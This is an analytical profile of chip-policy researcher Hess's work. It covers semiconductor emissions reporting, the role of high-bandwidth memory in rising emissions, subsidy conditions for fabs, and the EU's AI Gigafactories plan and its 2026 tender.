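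The emissions figures on the website also depend heavily on what companies choose to count. Wolfspeed, an American maker of power chips, reported scope 3 emissions of more than 300 million tonnes in 2023, 13 times as much as Intel. Wolfspeed includes the energy that products containing its chips use over their lifetimes, and Intel does not. The scope 3 total for 2023 is 395.3 million tonnes with Wolfspeed and 87.4 million without it. Samsung's reported figure rose from 18 million tonnes in 2023 to more than 105 million in 2024, and interface also attributes Samsung's high total to the inclusion of lifetime energy use.

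Data on energy and direct emissions are easier to compare but also have gaps. interface notes that companies revise old figures, use "energy" and "electricity" interchangeably and often combine front-end and back-end manufacturing. Companies also measure progress in different units, such as emissions per wafer layer or per dollar of revenue. The choice of unit can reverse the trend, since emissions rise per square centimetre of silicon but fall per transistor as chips become more advanced. Hess and Semenova recommend that the industry agree on one unit, preferably silicon area, and report separately for each type and generation of chip.

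### Memory chips and the increase in 2024

Direct emissions from the 29 companies rose from 15.4 million tonnes in 2015 to 27.3 million in 2021, then fell to 19.2 million in 2023 as demand for chips slumped and companies installed more abatement equipment. In 2024, emissions rose by 7%. Hess and Nowicka suggest in *Direct Emissions in Semiconductor Manufacturing Are Increasing Again* (2026) that AI's demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is partly responsible for the increase.

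HBM consists of DRAM chips, which computers use as short-term memory. Manufacturers stack the chips and place them beside an AI processor to feed it data quickly. Nvidia's GB300 processor has 288 gigabytes of HBM, 50% more than the previous model.

Hess and Nowicka explain that adding layers to a wafer increases emissions because it requires more etching and cleaning with fluorinated gases, some of which escape each time. A fab etches deep, narrow trenches into the layers by using a fluorinated gas to remove the material that a hard mask leaves exposed. The mask, usually made of carbon, keeps the trench walls from collapsing. Deposition and etching leave residues, including carbon from the masks, which the fab cleans away with more fluorinated gas before it continues.

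This account fits 3D NAND better, a storage memory in which a fab builds many layers of memory cells on one wafer and etches through all of them. Hess and Semenova had used almost the same explanation for 3D NAND in 2025. An HBM stack consists of separate chips that the manufacturer joins after making their circuits, so a taller stack does not mean deeper trenches in each chip. HBM does need extra etching for the connections that run vertically through the chips. According to Micron, a fab also gives up three bits of ordinary memory for each bit of HBM it makes, so the same amount of memory requires about three times as much wafer processing.

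The company figures seem to support the AI explanation at first. SK Hynix, which had 51% of the HBM market in 2024, increased its direct emissions from 2.3 to 3.7 million tonnes. Hess and Nowicka do not name the years, but DitchCarbon's database entry *SK Hynix* gives 2.34 million tonnes for 2023, so the increase evidently took place in 2024. This increase of 1.4 million tonnes was slightly larger than the whole sample's rise of 1.3 million, so the other 28 companies together emitted about as much as the year before. Emissions stayed level at Micron, which had hardly any HBM business before February 2024.

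However, HBM made up only about 5% of the DRAM market in 2024, and Hess and Nowicka acknowledge that ordinary DRAM was the main source of demand. If the 5% refers to the amount of memory, Micron's ratio implies that HBM took about 14% of DRAM wafers.

Recovery from the slump could explain much more. The memory market shrank by 37% in 2023, and manufacturers used only between 60% and 70% of their capacity. A fab that raises its utilisation from 65% to 90% processes 38% more wafers and needs more gas, whatever kind of memory it makes. AI may have driven part of this recovery too, since data centres also buy ordinary memory, but the emissions data do not distinguish the effect of AI from that of the wider recovery.

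Reporting changes add further uncertainty. The website highlights any change of more than 20% in a year as a possible sign of new reporting practices or poor data, and SK Hynix's increase was about 60%. Hess and Nowicka do not discuss whether SK Hynix changed its method, but they note that Samsung, the second-largest HBM supplier, included NF3 in its direct emissions for the first time in 2024. In *Samsung Electronic's response to greenhouse gas emission allegations* (2026), Samsung Electronics attributes its entire increase that year to NF3 and other accounting changes, and states that its emissions fell under the old rules. That statement concerns total emissions, but if it is also true of direct emissions, the real increase across the sample was smaller than 7%.

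The first company data for 2025 do not show a simple link between AI demand and emissions. In its annual sustainability report, Samsung Electronics (2026) describes an "explosive" increase in chip demand, including for HBM, and reports chip sales 17% higher than in 2024. It also reports that its chip division's total emissions fell again, although it was opening new production lines. The company installed three more large gas-treatment systems, for a total of 55, and bought more renewable energy. Direct emissions could therefore have risen even though the total fell.

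SK Hynix plans to raise the efficiency of its gas treatment from 93% in 2023 to 95% by 2030. This would cut the share of gas that gets through from 7% to 5%, but a 40% increase in gas use would cancel the gain. Growth on that scale is plausible. HBM's share of the DRAM market doubled to 10% in 2025, and The Korea Times' *SK hynix posts record 2025 profit on AI memory boom* (2026) reports that the company's operating profit more than doubled that year. According to Hess and Nowicka, SK Hynix had announced by January 2026 that it had buyers for all the memory it could make that year. They expect HBM's effect to show in the emissions data for 2025 and 2026.

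### Conditions for subsidies

In the 2024 study, Hess cautiously suggests that governments could begin with minimum requirements for chipmakers, such as a certain share of renewable energy or investment in less harmful chemicals, and compares this with how the United States carried out its CHIPS Act. For a fab that receives public money, such requirements would amount to environmental conditions on the subsidy. In 2025 she and Semenova added that governments should encourage a common reporting standard, though the European Commission was then proposing to reduce companies' sustainability reporting.

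The argument against conditions is that they could drive away the fabs Europe wants. Governments subsidise fabs because companies might otherwise build them elsewhere. Every condition makes a European site more expensive, so the government has to pay more or accept a greater risk of losing the project. If the company then builds in Taiwan or South Korea, Europe remains dependent on imports and the fab may run on dirtier electricity. Strict rules on chemicals could also stop production where the chemicals have no substitute. Hess has less reason than most to accept the supply-security argument, since she and Kleinhans argued in 2021 that subsidised fabs would do little to prevent the next shortage.

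The objections are strongest against rules on gases and chemicals that fabs cannot replace for a decade or more. Abatement would make a better condition for subsidies. Companies can design it into a new fab, whereas older buildings often lack the space, so the best time to require it is when a government is helping to pay for construction. A renewable energy requirement would have to exclude most certificates, or companies could meet it without any new wind or solar plants being built. Hess prefers long-term contracts to buy power from a specific renewable project, which have a better record of getting new plants built. She and her co-authors do not estimate what such conditions would cost or how many companies they would drive away.

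## AI Gigafactories and her present role, 2025–2026

In 2025 Hess began to examine what Europe would get for subsidising data centres, as she had done for fabs. On 9 April the European Commission had published its AI Continent Action Plan, which proposed two kinds of computing site. Nineteen AI Factories would each have the computing capacity of up to 25,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI processor, and would serve researchers, start-ups and smaller companies. Five AI Gigafactories, each with the capacity of at least 100,000 H100s, would train and run frontier models, the largest and most capable AI systems. A €20 billion fund would cover about a third of each Gigafactory's capital cost.

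Hess responded within a month in *Eine Gigafactory reicht vorerst* ("One Gigafactory is enough for now") (2025), an opinion piece for Süddeutsche Zeitung Dossier. She proposed that Europe build one pilot site, study its effects and only then decide on more. She expected this to save billions and reduce the strain on the environment, but it would delay any further sites. The Commission now wants the first sites to operate by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). On that timetable, a decision based on a pilot's results could hardly come before 2029.

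### Who would fill a Gigafactory

Hess made the fuller case in October 2025 with Felix Sieker of the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. Their paper, *Built for Purpose?*, argues that the Commission saw a lack of computing power as the main reason for Europe's weakness in AI and paid too little attention to who would use the new sites.

Hess and Sieker first looked for organisations that could use so much capacity by counting the models trained with more than 10^25 operations. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first to reach that scale, in March 2023. The research group Epoch AI had listed 33 such models by June 2025, and Hess and Sieker added three. Five American labs developed 25 of these 36 models, including nine from OpenAI. The French company Mistral was the only European developer, with two. The brief lists six as Chinese, but its chart shows that one of them belongs to the Saudi oil company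 Aramco.

Such counts rely on outside estimates of training compute, which Anthropic said in December 2026 have typically been too high for its models. Hess and Sieker concede that the evidence for one of their three additions, the Chinese model GLM-4.6, is inconclusive. Neither problem affects the result for Europe, since Mistral would have two of 31 models even without Anthropic's five. The count is less useful as a ranking of the best labs because it leaves out the Chinese company DeepSeek, which Hess and Sieker elsewhere name among the leading developers.

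As their second piece of evidence, Hess and Sieker mapped existing and planned sites in the United States and Europe with more than 30,000 processors, and sorted them by who uses them. Google, Meta and xAI build their own sites. Other sites have an anchor customer, a single large user whose commitment keeps the processors busy. OpenAI is the anchor customer in seven of the 11 entries. The remaining sites rent capacity to many clients. Much of the map consists of announcements, and Hess and Sieker could not find the number of processors for many sites.

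An operator that has spent billions on processors cannot afford to leave them idle, so a Gigafactory needs either an anchor customer or many smaller ones. Hess and Sieker find that only frontier labs have enough work to be an anchor, and Europe has only one such lab, Mistral. It was to be the anchor customer of another project, a campus south of Paris for which the cloud company Fluidstack had announced 500,000 H100 equivalents, five times the minimum for a Gigafactory.

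Hess and Sieker therefore recommend that the sites serve many clients. They accept that training frontier models would then probably no longer be a Gigafactory's purpose. Developers usually do the first and longest stage of training in one place, on thousands of closely connected processors. A company that adapts a finished model to its own data needs far fewer processors, and operators can spread the work of answering users' requests over several sites.

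If a typical client kept 100 processors busy around the clock, an operator would need 800 clients to use 80% of a 100,000-processor site.

These clients can already use neoclouds, cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI processors. Many of them began as cryptocurrency miners. Hess and Sieker warn that neoclouds are often cheaper than a Gigafactory would be and can provide capacity sooner. One of them, Sesterce, had announced two sites in eastern France with 500,000 H100 equivalents each by 2030, twice the minimum for all five Gigafactories together. If demand grew more slowly than these companies expected, they would probably cut prices. Some leading neoclouds, such as Nebius and Nscale, are European, so a customer who wants to avoid American providers would not need a Gigafactory either.

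Hess and Sieker think the sites should compete on services instead of price. Staff could help companies get started, offer them ready-made software and support them afterwards. A site could also concentrate on one or two industries, such as cars in Germany or health and media in Spain. They propose three tests for bids:

- **Demand:** does the bidder estimate how much computing its customers will need, and can it show commitments such as letters of intent?
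- **Purpose:** is the goal realistic for the AI industry that Europe actually has?
- **Value:** what does the site offer that large cloud companies and neoclouds do not?

The evidence against relying on a European lab as the anchor client is strong. The evidence for the multi-client model is much weaker, because Hess and Sieker do not estimate how much computing smaller clients would buy and describe that demand as hard to assess. They arrive at this model mostly by ruling out the other. A neocloud could also copy the services they recommend. Their first test is valuable because it would make bidders produce the figures that the brief lacks.

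### From plan to tender

The EU adopted Regulation 2026/150, the legal basis for the Gigafactories, in January 2026. *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), by the digital policy think tank Open Future, explains that the regulation gave governments two ways to support a site, either by helping to pay for the processors or by promising to buy computing time once the site was running.

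Hess spoke about the plan in Vienna that March, while bidders were still waiting for the selection criteria. In *A Critical Appraisal of the EU AI Compute Strategy*, Hess (2026) compared three official descriptions of a Gigafactory. The action plan, from April 2025, covers developing and training very large models. A call for expressions of interest from the same month adds deploying them, and the regulation covers the "complete lifecycle" up to large-scale use. She concludes on her slide that there is "no agreement on the purpose!" That is a little harsh, because each text widens the one before without contradicting it. But she was right that training and everyday use call for different designs, and a description that covers every use gives bidders little guidance on what to build.

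She also expanded the three tests into a longer list of questions. She asked how much demand would come from ministries and critical sectors, how much of the work would be training, and why a customer should choose a Gigafactory over a European neocloud.

The call for tenders followed on 30 July 2026. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives the sizes in the table, and ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026) gives the purpose.

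| | Plan of April 2025 | Call of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Five | Up to seven |
| Minimum size | 100,000 H100 equivalents each | Four with 75,000 AI processors, three with 100,000 |
| Public money | €20 billion fund for about a third of capital costs | Up to €10 billion from the EU and member states, to buy computing time |
| Purpose | Train and run frontier models | Train, adapt and run advanced models for companies, researchers and public bodies |

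The call solves the problem of the missing anchor customer by having governments take the role, an option Hess and Sieker had not considered. The EU promises to buy computing time worth up to 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and the participating states must at least match this. Together, these commitments come to about a third of that cost, similar to the share in the 2025 plan. But the operator now has to raise the money first and gets the public share only once the site is running.

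Little of that money is certain. Open Future puts the EU's firm commitment at €1 billion, which the states would at least double. €2 billion split equally among seven sites is less than €300 million each, while the Commission estimates that a site will cost at least €4–5 billion. A further €4 billion from the EU depends on its post-2027 budget, which the EU has not yet adopted.

A guaranteed buyer may also not use all the capacity it pays for. If a ministry buys more processor hours than it needs, the operator still gets paid, but taxpayers fund idle machines. The German government seems to have seen this risk. According to a parliamentary question in the Bundestag, it planned to contribute €805 million to a Gigafactory, and Handelsblatt reported that it had invited federal and state officials to a workshop in January 2026 to commit their own computing needs to a German site.

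One of the tender's requirements is similar to Hess and Sieker's first test. Bidders must show "market traction and customer engagement", for example through letters of intent or signed contracts. Any careful investor would ask for the same, and there is no evidence that the Commission took the requirement from the brief.

The tender is less clear about what would make a Gigafactory different. The company in charge must be under EU control, and its core technical work must take place in the EU. But large American cloud companies may be anchor customers, especially in the early years, and the services they sell from the site need not meet all the sovereignty conditions. Hess and Sieker had treated these companies as competitors of the Gigafactories. As customers they could fill the sites, since the Commission expects Amazon, Microsoft and Google to account for about 65% of demand for European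 data centres by 2028. Europe would then have more computing capacity on its territory, but American companies would control some of it. The tender requires a bidder that starts with a few large customers to explain how it will find others over time.

### Is the demand there?

The Commission's main argument for building now is the EU's dependence on other countries, which supply more than 80% of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026). Proof of demand might also take a long time to appear, because European companies that need AI processors today rent them from existing providers, often American ones, and few will sign contracts for a site that has not been built.

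*KI-Rechenzentren in Deutschland* (Fox, Schnitzer and Privitera, 2025) supports the case for more capacity. It concludes that the data centres announced in Germany would together fall far short of projected demand, and that a Gigafactory would be at least 50 times smaller than the largest clusters announced worldwide. But a national forecast cannot show that a particular site will find customers at the price it has to charge.

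Investor interest is also weak evidence of demand. A question in the Bundestag (2025) cites press reports that 76 parties wanted to build Gigafactories and could mobilise €230 billion of private capital. These parties were offering to supply computing power, and the figures do not show who would buy it.

Hess and Sieker also doubt that computing power is all Europe lacks. They point to narrower access to training data and a shortage of researchers. In 2022, 57% of the world's top AI researchers worked in the United States, and 16% in Britain, France and Germany combined. If they are right, new sites alone will not produce many new European labs.

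The best evidence so far comes from Munich, where Deutsche Telekom opened an AI data centre in February 2026. That November, Bernhard reported in *Ausverkauft* ("Sold out") that the site had no capacity left and that Telekom would double the number of processors. Its customers include Siemens, Daimler Truck and several smaller companies, and developers are using it to train Soofi, a German language model. Telekom's Ferri Abolhassan said that Daimler Truck could now test new vehicle functions in less than a day instead of seven. He added that mid-sized companies need someone to guide them, which Hess and Sieker also assume in their argument about services.

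The Munich site is therefore evidence for the multi-client model, though on a much smaller scale. It will have 20 megawatts after the expansion. In Hess and Sieker's map, the sites with 100,000 H100 equivalents and a listed power figure need at least 150 megawatts. Abolhassan said he could easily fill another six or seven floors, but he has an obvious interest in saying so.

Telekom had not decided whether to invest in a Gigafactory, even though its data centre was full. Its chief executive, Tim Höttges, said the tender disappointed him. By his account, the public guarantee of 30–35% applies only to the computing equipment and amounts to at most 10–15% of a site's use, while operators would have to reserve 60% of their capacity for the public sector, which his investors could not finance. Höttges was a possible bidder seeking better terms, so his figures should be treated with some caution,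 but the 30–35% fits the EU's 17% plus an equal share from the states. He also said that land and electricity were not the limiting factors. For Telekom at least, the main obstacle is the one Hess and Sieker identified.

CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, puts more weight on energy and recommends that the EU concentrate the Gigafactories in countries with clean, cheap electricity, because sites spread across Europe for political balance might not get enough power. Hess had raised the energy problem in her May 2025 opinion piece. CEPS adds that large sites in remote areas may be poorly suited to running finished AI models, since users want quick answers and the work does not have to happen in one place. This is also a problem for the multi-client model, because many of its customers would mainly want to run AI models. Distance from users matters less for jobs that can wait, such as analysing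 a company's documents overnight.

CEPS also warns against depending on Nvidia. According to the documentation centre CDE Almería (2026), the Commission has since signed letters of intent with three American chip companies, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, to secure processors for the sites. The tender encourages operators to add European-designed hardware gradually. Until they do, the Gigafactories will reduce Europe's dependence on foreign data centres more than on foreign chips.

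Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026, but the organisers extended the deadline a week before. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now gives two dates, 3 December 2026 and 4 February 2027. The Commission had expected to choose the winners by early 2027, with construction starting that year. It is not yet known how many customers the bidders have found or how many of those are European.

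### Lead of the chip programme

Hess succeeded Kleinhans as lead of Global Chip Dynamics, interface's chip programme. In September 2025 the Stiftung Neue Verantwortung web page for the 2022 paper on supply chain monitoring still listed him as lead and her as senior policy researcher. She was lead by January 2026, so she probably took over in the autumn or early winter, around the time the Gigafactory brief came out. She and Sieker thanked Kleinhans for his comments on the brief, and he has since left the team.

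Her closest colleague on recent work is Maria Nowicka, with whom she wrote the 2026 analysis of chipmakers' direct emissions. In an online seminar, they connected that research with the Gigafactories, arguing that a site's purpose determines which processors it needs, and so affects how much electricity it uses and how much pollution comes from making its chips. In their view, governments miss these effects because they plan data centres, chip production and energy supply too separately.

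On 19 May 2026 Hess spoke at re:publica, a conference on digital society in Berlin, with Catherine Schneider, who studies the AI workforce at interface. Their talk was called "GPU Dreams, Human Realities: Rethinking Europe's AI Infrastructure Push". In August 2026 the conference website still listed Hess as lead of Global Chip Dynamics at interface.
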